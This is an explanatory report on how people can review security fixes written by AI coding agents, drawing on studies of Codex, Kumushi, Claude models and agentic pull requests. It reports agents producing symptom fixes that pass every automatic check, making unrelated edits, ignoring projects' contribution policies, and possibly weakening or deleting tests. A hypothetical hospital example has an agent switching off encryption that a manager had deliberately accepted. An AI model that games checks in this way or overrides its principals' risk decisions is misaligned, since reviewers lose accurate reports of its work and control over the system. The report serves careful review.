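Once the approver has the sentence, they need to check whether it would still be true after the change. The location of the edit is a useful clue, but it isn't enough to tell. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, an error could make the parser move its position marker back past the start of the text. Codex and Kumushi edited the same part of the same function. Kumushi limited the backward move so that the marker could never pass the start. Codex added checks that worked only if the parser had already recorded that it was at the end of its input, so an error that reached this code before then could still move the marker too far back.

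Wang and colleagues had people make this judgement for 305 patches, 153 from Codex and 152 from Kumushi. Every patch had already stopped the PoC, passed the project's tests and withstood the variants that a fuzzer found in 12 hours. The eight raters were graduate students with more than a year's experience in vulnerability research, and three of them assessed each bug. Their procedure would also work for an approver:

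1. They rebuilt the software's environment and ran the PoC.
2. They identified the root cause from the crash report and the program's behaviour. They consulted the developers' patch only as a reference, because official fixes can also be incomplete.
3. They assessed each patch without knowing which tool had written it or what the other raters thought.
4. They labelled it a root-cause fix or a symptom fix and wrote a justification that referred to the root cause.
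5. They searched the patch separately for edits unrelated to the flaw.

The raters classed 57 of the 305 patches, or 19 per cent, as symptom fixes by majority vote, although all 57 had passed every automatic check. The most common kind, with 20 cases, was a guard at the crash site. Others replaced a bad value with a harmless one or let the program tolerate corrupted data without preventing the corruption.

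Two raters assessing the same patch agreed 81 per cent of the time for Codex and 86 per cent for Kumushi. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi. Wang and colleagues attribute these modest values to the high share of root-cause fixes, which makes chance agreement more likely. Pairs of trained raters still disagreed about one time in six, so a high-risk fix deserves a second reviewer.

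The study is less useful for choosing a tool, because the researchers built Kumushi themselves and gave it guidelines on writing good fixes that Codex didn't receive. The raters judged 84.9 per cent of Kumushi's patches and 77.8 per cent of Codex's to be root-cause fixes. When they compared the two tools' patches for the same bug, they preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, with 37 ties.

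### Trying variants of the attack

A fuzzer can produce variants of a PoC automatically, and it works best when it starts from the original PoC, as it did on PatchBench. When Shen and colleagues started from general inputs instead, ten minutes of fuzzing produced a median of only four new PoCs per vulnerability. Longer runs can also expose incomplete fixes. In the Kumushi study, 174 of Codex's patches stopped the original PoC and passed the project's tests, but 21 of them, or 12 per cent, failed on a variant the fuzzer found within 12 hours.

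*AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how language models can write the small programs that connect a library to a fuzzer, and can also create starting inputs, run the fuzzer and interpret the results.

Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, however, and many attacks don't cause one. For example, plexus-utils, a Java library that the build tool Maven and related software use to unpack archives, had a flaw that let an archive place files outside the folder the user had chosen. An attacker could do this by starting a file's name with "../", which refers to the parent folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path began with the path of the chosen folder.

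The check tested whether a file's path started with the same characters as the chosen folder's path, so if the folder was /tmp/x/target, the program also accepted a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL. The original attack no longer worked, so rerunning it would not have revealed the gap. The maintainers closed the gap more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the folder's name.

Iranmanesh and colleagues use an attacking agent to look for such gaps. After a repair agent blocks the first PoC, the attacking agent searches the patched program for another way to exploit the same flaw. The repair agent must then block that exploit too, and the process continues for up to four rounds. They tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a fix that had blocked the original PoC.

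The system confirmed each exploit by running it, but it didn't check automatically that the exploit took a truly different route. The researchers therefore treat 41 per cent as an upper limit on how often a distinct gap remained. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so the rate might fall with a stronger repair agent or rise with a stronger attacker.

To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote a separate set of PoCs by hand and hid them from the agents. All of these PoCs worked on the vulnerable program and failed after the official fix. Patches from the full process blocked 84.7 per cent of them on average, compared with 78.1 per cent for patches an agent wrote in one pass. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability, which is small compared with the cost of a reviewer's time.

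The process produced an accepted patch for 98 of the 101 vulnerabilities, but 22 of those patches failed to block at least one of the hidden PoCs. In four runs, the attacking agent was still finding new exploits when it reached the last round. A search that finds no exploit is therefore only limited evidence that a fix is complete, and the strength of that evidence depends on how long and how widely the agent searched. A person can direct the search by listing other ways into the same code, such as absolute paths, different text encodings or a second function that accepts the same data.

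### Searching for the same error elsewhere

In *Trusted code*, the security company Sophos advises reviewers to use every fix as a prompt to look for the same mistake elsewhere, because the developer may have repeated it. Iranmanesh and colleagues found the faulty path comparison from plexus-utils in other projects' official fixes. In the 1Password study, Mierczuk and colleagues observed that models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code paths.

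A text search finds only code that matches the search text. While working on libxml2, Codex searched for the expression that moved the position marker backwards, found one instance, and concluded that the flaw existed only there. It never opened the function that had left the marker in a dangerous position.

A better search starts from a general description of the mistake. For plexus-utils, that might be "code that compares two paths as text to decide whether one folder contains the other". An agent can then look for code that does this, however it is written, and a person can decide which results matter. If the search finds more cases, separate fixes are usually easier to review. OpenAI recommends keeping each fix narrow for this reason.

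### Running the old tests and trying valid inputs: PHP

Regression tests should run on both the original and the patched program, since some failures are random or caused by the machine rather than the fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues count a failure against a patch only when a fresh comparison with the original program indicates that the patch caused it.

Passing the old tests is weak evidence, however, because they may not cover the behaviour that the fix changes. Le and colleagues illustrate this with GH-13094, a flaw in the web programming language PHP. PHP's range() function takes a start and an end value and returns a list of the values between them. To decide whether both values were text, the function added the internal numbers for their types and checked whether the total was high enough. A decimal number and an array could also reach that total, so the call range(9.9, []) made PHP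 treat a value that wasn't text as text, and the program crashed.

PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the two types. A more defensive alternative checks both values just before the dangerous operation and reports an error unless both are text. Both fixes stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older regression tests.

But PHP is also meant to accept a mixture of numbers and text. In the call range(9.9, '0'), PHP should convert the text '0' to a number and return a list of numbers. The developers' fix does this, while the defensive fix rejects the call with an error. A website that relied on such calls would stop working after the update, even though every existing test had passed.

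The developers included a test for this exact call with their fix. Without such a test, an approver has to rely on the documentation, existing uses of the function or someone who knows the project. The agent's own tests may not help, because if the agent treats mixed values as invalid in range(), it may also write a test that expects the error.

Automatically comparing a patched program's output with that of a correctly repaired version can leave fewer faulty patches for reviewers to find. When Shen and colleagues dropped this comparison, the agents' average score rose by 8.1 percentage points, because that share of patches changed the program's behaviour but passed every other check.

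In practice, the approver has no correctly repaired version to compare against. Shen and colleagues suggest using the vulnerable program instead, and running it and the patched one on inputs that crash neither. A correct fix may change some results on purpose. The right repair for mruby, for example, changes the output of calls that had silently used the wrong arguments. A person has to decide which differences are desirable for the project, but the comparison can reduce thousands of inputs to a short list.

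### What maintainer tests reveal

In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University measured this problem using 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects, including PHP's range() flaw. Of these bugs, 62 were in Go programs, 25 in Rust, and 25 in C or C++. For every bug, the project's developers had added or substantially changed a test as part of their fix. The researchers removed the project's history, which might have contained the answer, and gave the agent a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the program, but not the PoC.

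The same open-source coding agent, OpenCode, ran with three generations of Anthropic's Claude models. The table shows the percentage of bugs whose patch passed each check. The last column shows how many of the patches that stopped the PoC failed the maintainer tests.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes regression tests | Passes maintainer tests | Stops the PoC but fails maintainer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
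| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

The newest of the three models did much better on the maintainer tests, but about a third of its apparently successful fixes still failed them. Nearly all the patches passed the regression tests, with little difference between the models. So even when a fix stops the PoC and passes the regression tests, an approver has good reason to check how it handles valid inputs.

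In a second experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the PoCs for the Go bugs as readable code. The share of patches that stopped the PoCs rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent, but the share that passed the maintainer tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent. If an agent already had the PoC, as most commercial tools do, testing its patch against a variant it wasn't given provides stronger evidence that the patch closes the hole.

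A valid fix can fail a maintainer test if the test is too narrow. For instance, a test might require a particular error message when another would serve just as well. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may be too narrow or incomplete, and they treat the pass rate as a lower limit on the quality of the patches. The 32.7 per cent may therefore include some acceptable fixes. For range(), the failure was justified because PHP is meant to accept the call.

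The projects in the study are also probably better maintained than average, because each had a reproducible build and a suitable test. The bugs are old and public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes during training. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as general failure rates and put more weight on the large differences between the checks.

Teams that automate this step should watch for conflicts between tests. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent wrote a correct fix and extended an existing test. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the evaluation program couldn't add their version and recorded the fix as a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32 per cent of cases in one full run. The researchers solved this by restoring the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

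### Looking for new weaknesses and unrelated edits

The same precaution protects against a more serious problem, which is that an agent that can edit the tests can also weaken or delete them, by mistake or otherwise. A successful result would then mean little. Iranmanesh and colleagues copy the PoCs before the repair agent starts and undo any changes it makes to them. A team can do the same with its regression tests and ask a person to approve any test change that is needed.

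Automatic tools can find some of the weaknesses a fix introduces. On PatchBench, patches from the 11 agents passed the check for new memory errors on ordinary inputs 95.7 per cent of the time on average. A code scanner can look for other known patterns. Both are likely to miss a removed permission check or a new error message that reveals private data, unless someone has written a rule or test for it.

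For this part of the review, Iranmanesh and colleagues had two people assess each patch independently, without telling them which model or set-up had produced it. The reviewers looked for:

- unintended changes to what the program does
- security checks that the patch removed or weakened
- changes to the build system
- tests that the patch deleted or bypassed
- new security risks.

The reviewers settled disagreements together and rejected only one patch. Their list didn't include completeness, which helps explain why they accepted the 22 patches that failed a hidden PoC. Reviewers who check a patch for side effects still need to search for variants.

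The raters in the Kumushi study found unrelated edits in 76 of 305 patches, or 25 per cent. Some agents reformatted code or reorganised neighbouring functions. Such edits were about as common in root-cause fixes as in symptom fixes, so they don't show that the fix is wrong, but they give the reviewer more to read and may break something else. OpenAI tells users to reject broad restructuring, unrelated tidying and any change that weakens another security control. It also asks them to review the "remaining proof gap", meaning whatever the tests have not shown, before they close a finding.

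### Warning signs in the changed lines

Some faults are visible in the patch before anyone runs a test. Shen and colleagues found four recurring patterns in patches that stopped the original PoC but failed a later check.

| Warning sign | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A small check next to the crash, such as a size limit or an early exit | In the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged one array just before it would overflow. Other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays. | Run variants of the PoC |
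| A change to later code that leaves the original mistake in place | In Assimp, which imports 3D models, a loop skipped a surface without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of surfaces in the result. | Compare outputs for valid files |
| Deleted code | In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Trail of Bits' agent Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. | Test the feature that used the code |
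| A condition that blocks more than the dangerous inputs | The defensive fix for PHP's range() function, which is not part of PatchBench, has this fault. | Try valid inputs near the dangerous ones |

The most common fault was a small local check, which accounted for 41 of the 81 faulty Codex patches and 47 of the 87 faulty Claude Code patches. The agents' checks were usually too narrow, so overly broad conditions were less common.

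None of these signs is enough to reject a fix. Deleting code is the right repair when a program releases the same memory twice, and a check added close to the crash is correct if the mistake is also there. The approver should ask the agent to explain why the root cause lies in the lines it changed, and then run the corresponding check.

Crash tests are least helpful when a fix changes later code or blocks too much. Of the 18 Codex patches that only comparing outputs caught, 15 left the original mistake in place and three blocked valid inputs. A team that tested only for crashes would have approved all 18 unless a reviewer noticed the problem in the code.

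## Checking a correct fix against cost, policy and intended use

A fix can pass every technical check and still be wrong for the organisation that uses it. Technical checks don't show how much the patched software costs to run, or whether a manager has decided to leave the weakness unfixed until a supplier replaces a machine.

Agents usually can't find such facts in the code. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) argues that source code rarely captures all of a company's unwritten business intent. Connecting an agent to internal documents helps only partly, because the documents are often out of date or contradict one another. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between what exists, which an agent can see in the code, and what should exist, which it can learn from information about the product.

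### A stronger password hash that needs 150 more processor cores

This example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any site that uses the same method. A company's website stores a hash of each password, a scrambled value that doesn't directly reveal the password. When someone logs in, the server hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Thieves who copy the database have to guess passwords and hash every guess, so the site uses bcrypt, a hashing method that is slow on purpose. Raising its cost setting by one doubles the work of computing each hash, both for the thieves and for the company's own servers.

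An agent finds bcrypt set to a cost factor of 10, reports this as weak and proposes raising it to 14, which multiplies the work of computing each hash by 2⁴, or 16. The patch is technically correct. New hashes are harder to crack, old passwords still work, and the regression tests pass. A test that logs in one user takes three quarters of a second longer, which nobody is likely to notice.

At its busiest, the site handles 200 logins a second. One hash at cost 10 keeps a processor core busy for 50 milliseconds. The number of cores needed for hashing is the number of logins per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes:

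- At cost 10, 200 × 0.05 = 10 cores.
- At cost 14, 200 × 0.8 = 160 cores.

If a core costs $30 a month to rent, the 150 extra cores add $4,500 a month, or $54,000 a year. A real service would need more than 160 cores, because these figures assume that every core is always busy and does nothing but hash passwords.

If nobody adds the cores, the original 10 can process only 12.5 logins a second. At the busiest time, the other 187.5 logins arriving each second join a queue, so the fix would cause an outage, with 11,250 logins waiting after one minute.

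Cost 14 also makes it easier to overload the site deliberately, because an attacker needs only a sixteenth as many false login attempts to occupy the same servers. MITRE, which maintains a public list of common software weaknesses, warns that slow hashing functions need special consideration to avoid this kind of denial of service.

The patch may also protect fewer people than it seems to. Bcrypt records the cost factor inside each hash, so existing hashes stay at cost 10. The site can rehash a password only when the user logs in, because only then does it have the actual password. Gupta's *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* gives code that checks the recorded cost after a successful login and rehashes the password if the cost is too low.

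If the agent changed only the number, existing users would gain nothing until they chose new passwords, and the extra load would build up slowly. If it also added rehashing at login, the load would rise almost at once, because each user's first login would need both the old check and the new hash. Together these would take 850 milliseconds, so the site would briefly need 170 cores. Restoring the old setting would not immediately end the slowdown, because hashes already made at cost 14 would still take 800 milliseconds to check.

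### What current advice recommends

The agent could defend its choice by citing OWASP, a non-profit whose security advice many developers follow. According to Gupta, OWASP's current advice is to set bcrypt's cost factor "as large as verification server performance will allow", with a minimum of 10. The advice also sets a limit of one second per hash.

The old setting therefore already met the minimum. Cost 14, which takes 800 milliseconds, is also acceptable, but only if the servers can handle it. The right setting under OWASP's guidance depends on server capacity and login traffic, so an agent that sees only the code can't work it out.

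Whether a bcrypt cost factor is practical also depends on the hardware. In November 2026, Gupta timed bcrypt on a laptop processor from 2019. Hashing took 94 milliseconds at cost factor 10 and 1,728 milliseconds at cost factor 14, well over OWASP's limit. At cost factor 14, a system handling 200 logins a second would need about 346 cores of that speed.

*Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026) recommends a higher minimum, cost 12, for older systems that still use bcrypt. Whited suggests that adding about a quarter of a second to a login may be an acceptable trade-off. The document is an unfinished draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, so its numbers may change.

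| bcrypt cost | Time per hash in the example | Cores for 200 logins a second | Time on Gupta's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 ms | 10 | 94 ms |
| 11 | 100 ms | 20 | 214 ms |
| 12 | 200 ms | 40 | 394 ms |
| 13 | 400 ms | 80 | 866 ms |
| 14 | 800 ms | 160 | 1,728 ms |

Cost 12 looks like the best starting point for this company. It meets both minimums, stays under a quarter of a second and needs 30 extra cores instead of 150. But each guess would take a thief only four times as much work as before, instead of 16 times.

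### Questions and compromises

Before choosing, the approver should ask how many logins the site handles in its busiest minute, how long a hash takes on the production servers and what else runs on them. They should also ask why the agent chose 14. A written company policy would be a much stronger reason than the agent's general preference for higher numbers.

The approver also needs to know what protection the company would be paying for. Slower password hashing helps only after someone has stolen the password database. An attacker would still guess a password such as "123456" within the first few tries, however slow the hashing is. The change also doesn't protect against phishing, where a user gives the password away.

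Several compromises could give the company much of the protection for less:

- **Different costs for different accounts.** Administrators could have cost 14 and everyone else cost 12. If one login in 100 is an administrator's, the site needs about 41 cores.
- **A different method.** OWASP's first choice is Argon2id, which also uses a lot of memory and so makes large-scale guessing more expensive. With OWASP's baseline setting, it took 71 milliseconds on Gupta's laptop, less than bcrypt at cost 10.
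- **A pepper.** This is a secret that the server adds to every password before hashing and keeps outside the database. Thieves who steal only the database can't test their guesses without it. Whited recommends a pepper where the login method allows one, but the company has to store the secret safely and be able to replace it.
- **Fewer logins.** The site could limit repeated attempts or keep users logged in for longer. Longer sessions, however, give someone who steals a login cookie more time to use it.

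Moving to Argon2id would require another decision about settings. OWASP's baseline uses 19 MiB of memory per hash, while Whited's draft sets a minimum of 2 GiB, over 100 times as much. If each hash took one second, 200 logins a second would occupy 400 GiB of memory at the draft's minimum. An agent told only to follow best practice could justify either memory setting.

### Contracts, regulation and internal policy

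Suppose the company has promised a business customer that 95 per cent of logins will finish within 500 milliseconds, and owes a refund if they don't. Cost 14 would break that promise because each hash alone takes 800 milliseconds, and buying more cores would shorten the queue without making individual hashes faster. Cost 13 would leave only 100 milliseconds for the rest of the login.

Contracts can also require a company to notify customers before it removes an old interface. If customers are entitled to 30 days' notice, a correct fix that removes the interface today puts the company in breach. The code may show that the interface is insecure, but the notice period is in a document that developers rarely read.

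Regulation can rule out a technically stronger method. Some government, healthcare and financial systems must use cryptography approved under FIPS 140, a US standard, and PBKDF2 is the only common password-hashing method that qualifies. Gupta rates it the weakest of the four main methods against guessing with graphics processors, so an agent might reasonably propose replacing it with Argon2id. That would be the wrong fix for a supplier that must meet FIPS 140. The supplier might do better to raise PBKDF2's number of repetitions to the 600,000 that OWASP recommends for its common SHA-256 version.

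Rules can also force a company to act sooner than it would like. Czarniak points out that binding directives from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, override an organisation's own priorities. A manager whose system falls under such a directive can't postpone the fix just because the budget is tight.

Internal policies may cover how a fix is made as well as what it does. Czarniak recommends keeping a permanent record of which model proposed a fix, which tests it passed and who approved the merge, so the company can satisfy auditors. A correct patch without such a record could still cause problems at the next audit.

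Coding agents often break a project's written rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested agents against the contribution policies of software projects. Most of the leading agents produced working patches in 74.6 to 94.4 per cent of runs, but they followed only 51.8 to 63.8 per cent of the policies that applied. These policies cover matters such as AI-assisted contributions, not budgets or contracts. Agents would probably do worse with unwritten business rules.

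### Compatibility with customers' systems

The defensive fix for PHP's range() function would have broken websites that passed it a mixture of numbers and text. Compatibility problems are harder to find when the dependent software belongs to a customer, because neither the agent nor the approver can search its code.

Whited's draft on SASL, a framework for logging in to services such as email and chat, shows how a change to password storage can lock customers out. SCRAM, a family of SASL login methods, lets a program prove that it knows a password without sending it, and relies on PBKDF2. If an agent replaced all of a server's PBKDF2 records with Argon2id hashes, the server could no longer use SCRAM to check those users' passwords.

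The server could switch to a method called PLAIN, in which the program sends the password itself over an encrypted connection. But Whited advises that programs record the strongest method that has worked and reject weaker ones afterwards, so that an attacker can't force a less secure login. A customer's program that follows this advice would reject PLAIN. The company's tests might still pass, because its test program has no record of an earlier login.

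An approver could avoid this by keeping the PBKDF2 records until customers have moved to another method. The service owner would need to find out which customers still use SCRAM, perhaps from login records, and someone would have to tell those customers about the change.

### Behaviour that looks like a flaw but is intended

A website that teaches programming might run any code its visitors type. A scanner might flag this as remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of vulnerability, but blocking it would disable the site's main feature. It is more useful to check whether each visitor's code runs in an isolated environment where it can't reach other users' data.

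Approvers are more likely to miss less obvious cases. A price list that doesn't require a login might be a mistake, or the sales team might want everyone to see it. Broad permissions in a cloud system can also be either accidental or intended.

Czarniak observes that agents often produce working exploits for real technical flaws that turn out to be irrelevant, such as a bug that requires administrator access and gives the administrator no new powers. Even when an exploit works, the service owner has to confirm whether anyone should be able to do what it does.

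### Accepted risks

A hospital might have an imaging machine that supports only an old, weak form of encryption. The responsible manager has accepted this risk until a replacement arrives in March, and technicians have put the machine on a separate network. An AI agent then finds that the server receiving the machine's images still allows the old encryption, and turns that encryption off. This makes the server more secure but stops it from receiving the images.

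TechNadu's *AI Writes Code That Looks Right Until it Starts Missing Context* argues that AI tools lack information about why a team accepted, deferred or revisited a risk. The article is commentary and offers no measurements. Czarniak recommends requiring teams to formally document every exception to their patching rules. The approver can then look up those exceptions.

The record should include the reason for the decision, the person responsible and an expiry date. An old acceptance isn't enough reason to reject a fix, since circumstances may have changed. If the hospital's new machine has arrived early, the agent's fix is probably welcome. If someone has moved the old machine back onto the main network, the hospital now faces a larger risk than the manager accepted, and the manager needs to decide again.

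### Compensating controls: Ubuntu and Intel graphics

In a documented case from 2025, people removed a security protection because they thought another one made it unnecessary. In 2018, researchers published a class of attacks on processors, including Spectre. The attacks exploit speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting work before it is clear whether the result will be needed. The protections against these attacks slowed computers down.

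Intel and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, decided to switch off Spectre protections in Compute Runtime, software that lets programs use Intel graphics processors for general calculations. Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) reports a 20 per cent gain in performance. The companies' security teams reasoned that Ubuntu's kernel, the core of the operating system, already had protections against Spectre, so a second set in Compute Runtime was no longer worth the lost performance.

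Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* reports that Intel's own downloadable packages already shipped with the protections off. Canonical planned to turn them off from Ubuntu 25.10.

The decision depended on the kernel protections being present. Modified kernels may lack them, so Compute Runtime displays a warning to people who run one. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* described the security risk as unknown, a less confident assessment than the two companies gave.

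An agent looking only at Compute Runtime could easily propose turning the protections back on. The patch might work as intended but reduce users' performance by up to about a sixth for little benefit. An approver would need to know about the kernel protections and whether every affected computer has them. The agent's patch might be right for a company that builds its own kernels, which may lack those protections.

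### Timing

Suppose an online shop bans software releases from 15 November to 1 December, its busiest weeks, because even a short outage would be expensive. On 20 November, an AI agent proposes a correct fix for a flaw in the checkout page. The approver could make an exception to the ban, or block the known attack with a firewall rule and release the fix after the ban ends.

Delaying a fix is also risky. According to Czarniak, Mandiant's average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch is released. This average can include only exploited flaws, so it doesn't describe a typical bug, but it shows why a release ban needs an emergency procedure.

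Czarniak offers a sample formula for deciding how urgent a fix is. It combines three scores, each from 0 to 100:

Final score = (0.20 × severity) + (0.40 × asset) + (0.40 × threat)

Severity is the flaw's standard technical rating (out of 10) multiplied by 10. The asset score reflects how exposed the system is and how sensitive its data is. The threat score reflects how likely attacks are. Organisations can change the weights to suit their own view of risk.

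A checkout flaw with a moderate severity of 50 would score 90 if the page holds customer data (100) and relevant attackers are already exploiting the flaw (100). A flaw with a severity of 90 would score only 38 on an internal system with no sensitive data (25) if the attack is complex and theoretical (25). The checkout flaw may justify an exception to the release ban, while the internal flaw can probably wait.

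The formula measures the danger of leaving a flaw open. It doesn't include the cost of the fix, a promise to a customer or the chance of an outage. A high score can give an approver reason to act quickly, but the right action may still be a firewall rule or a different patch.

### How often projects reject fixes for such reasons

The closest evidence comes from open-source projects. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) started with 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,047, and a language model classified 675 of those as security-related. Maintainers had merged 354 of the 675 (52.4 per cent) and closed 219 without merging (32.4 per cent). The other 102 were still open.

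Two of the researchers independently sorted all 219 rejected pull requests into 14 categories, with almost perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). The table combines these categories into five broader groups, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Categories included | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | No feedback (85), ambiguous comments (11) | 96 | 43.8% |
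| Correctness and quality | Bugs or broken compatibility (23), poor design (13), failed or missing tests (9), code style (8) | 53 | 24.2% |
| Process | Inactivity (27), already done by others (11), opened only to run tests (7), obsolete (3), merge conflict (1) | 49 | 22.4% |
| Fit with the project | No meaningful improvement (12), conflict with project goals (5) | 17 | 7.8% |
| Distrust of AI-written code | Explicit lack of confidence (4) | 4 | 1.8% |

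Of the rejected changes, 17, or 7.8 per cent, were turned down for poor fit with the project. Only five of these, 2.3 per cent of the total, conflicted with a project's goals or direction. The other 12 offered no meaningful improvement, and nine of them came from GitHub's Copilot.

The true share of rejections over fit could be considerably higher, because nearly half of all rejections had no clear reason. Fit accounted for about 14 per cent of the 123 that did. The bug category also includes changes that broke compatibility, some of which may have been correct security fixes that would have stopped users' programs from working.

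The sample is also broader than the paper's title suggests, because the search terms included "crash", "race" and "payload", so a pull request could qualify without fixing a vulnerability. The researchers checked some of the model's positive labels by hand but none of the 372 pull requests it had excluded. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, when the agents were weaker than today's. A correct fix that maintainers merged and later reversed would count as accepted.

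Most importantly for a company, volunteers who run open-source projects seldom have to consider refunds, service contracts or a finance department, so the 7.8 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often a business would reject a correct fix.

Reasons for rejection are also missing in studies of other AI-written pull requests. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 306 rejected bug fixes, most of them not specifically about security. Three had low priority and one no longer suited the project's architecture. The researchers found no clear reason for the rejection of 151 fixes (49.3 per cent).

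*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed 35.7 per cent of 353 rejections to technical failures and 31.2 per cent to workflow reasons such as duplicates or inactivity. The remaining 33.1 per cent were unexplained. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), whose sample included some human-written changes, 67.9 per cent of 654 rejected pull requests had no clear reviewer feedback.

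None of these studies found that business reasons were common. But at least three of the four, including Rabbi and colleagues', used the same collection of pull requests, so their results aren't independent. Evidence from inside companies is even scarcer because discussions about budgets and contracts are usually private. The Ubuntu case is a real reversal, but people wrote the original protections, and the argument for removing them was partly technical. How often companies reject correct AI-written fixes for business reasons is still unknown.

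### Who can answer the approver's questions

The approver needs to recognise which questions a fix raises and whom to ask, but doesn't need to know every contract and budget. The service owner in this table is the person responsible for keeping the affected system running and useful.

| Question | Who can answer | In the password example |
|---|---|---|
| What will the fix cost at the busiest time, and is there money for it? | Service owner for the load, finance for the budget | 150 more cores, or $54,000 a year |
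| Does a contract promise speed, availability or notice of changes? | Legal, with measurements from the service owner | A 500-millisecond promise rules out cost 14 |
| Does a law, standard or company policy require or forbid this method? | Legal, with the security engineer | Customers who need FIPS 140 can't use Argon2id |
| Whose systems depend on the old behaviour? | Service owner | Other programs that read the password database may not understand Argon2id |
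| Is the reported behaviour really a flaw? | Service owner and security engineer | Cost 10 already meets OWASP's minimum |
| Has someone accepted this risk, and until when? | Security engineer, from the record of accepted risks | The team may already plan to replace bcrypt |
| Does another safeguard reduce the danger everywhere it needs to? | Security engineer | A pepper makes a stolen database harder to use |
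| Can the fix go live now, and can the team undo it? | Service owner | Hashes made at cost 14 stay slow after the setting changes back |

One person often can't answer all of these questions because they require knowledge from different jobs. A security engineer can estimate how much harder cost 14 makes an attack but may never have seen the customer's refund clause. A lawyer can find the clause but probably can't say how long a hash takes. Finance can approve $54,000 a year without knowing whether Argon2id would make most of that spending unnecessary.

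The service owner and the security engineer also have different incentives. The service owner's team has to deal with any outage and may pay for the extra cores, so it may prefer to leave the setting alone. The security engineer may face harder questions after a theft than after a morning of slow service. An approver who hears from both is more likely to learn the downsides of changing the setting and of waiting.

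The security engineer can explain the danger of staying at cost 10, but only a manager who is accountable for the system can accept that risk on the company's behalf. If the service owner and the security engineer disagree, that manager should make the decision and record the reasons.

Many fixes won't need this much consultation. Adding a missing bounds check to an internal library may not noticeably raise running costs and may affect only malformed input, so the security engineer and the service owner can deal with it quickly. Legal or finance should hear about a fix when it changes what customers can do, how much hardware the service needs or which approved methods it uses. In a small open-source project, one maintainer may have to answer every question, often without knowing who uses the software.

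## Checking fixes to cloud settings and access rules

Suppose two companies each keep files in a cloud storage bucket that anyone on the internet can read. One bucket holds scans of customers' passports, so the open access is a leak. The other holds the pages and pictures of the company's website, which visitors need to read. A scanner reports the same flaw in both, and an agent can write the same one-line fix, which makes the bucket private. The fix protects the first company's customers but takes the second company's website offline.

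Many companies define their storage buckets, servers and permissions in files, a practice called infrastructure as code. A tool such as Terraform turns these files into commands that change the running system. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that some changes, such as adding a disk to a server, happen while the server keeps running. Others destroy the server and create a new one, even if the edit changes only one value in the file. A mistake can affect users immediately because they don't have to install anything.

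Approvers also have fewer tests to rely on. Chauhan (2026) points out in *IaC-Guard-V* that infrastructure files lack automated test suites, so security scanners are the main check, and different scanners may disagree about the same file. Access flaws also seldom cause a crash that a test could catch. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoCedar* that one user's ability to read another's record is a defect only if a policy forbids it, and the code doesn't state that policy.

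### Repairs that change the wrong setting

Chauhan tested AI repairs on 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across groups of machines. Each file broke a different rule in Checkov, a widely used scanner. Chauhan ran three models on every file with three repair methods, for 630 runs. A repair passed if Checkov could read the new file, no longer reported the original problem and found no new kind of problem.

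One file set up servers with unencrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the servers' public internet addresses but left the disks unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might accept this edit because it looks like a security improvement. It would also have cut off any customers who had to reach those servers directly. Checkov still reported the missing encryption, and the model added it on the second attempt after receiving that result.

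The table shows the percentage of Terraform repairs that passed.

| Model | General request to fix the file | Details of the finding, one attempt | Details, with up to two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 34 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 32 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 | 42 | 70 |

The first column understates how well the models did, because the general request didn't name the finding and many of the test files contained several deliberate mistakes, so a model could repair a real problem and still fail. The second column is more surprising, because the models were told which rule the file broke. Chauhan suggests that the required answer format caused errors and that naming one resource led the models to overlook others with the same fault. On the simpler Kubernetes files, both Claude models passed every time.

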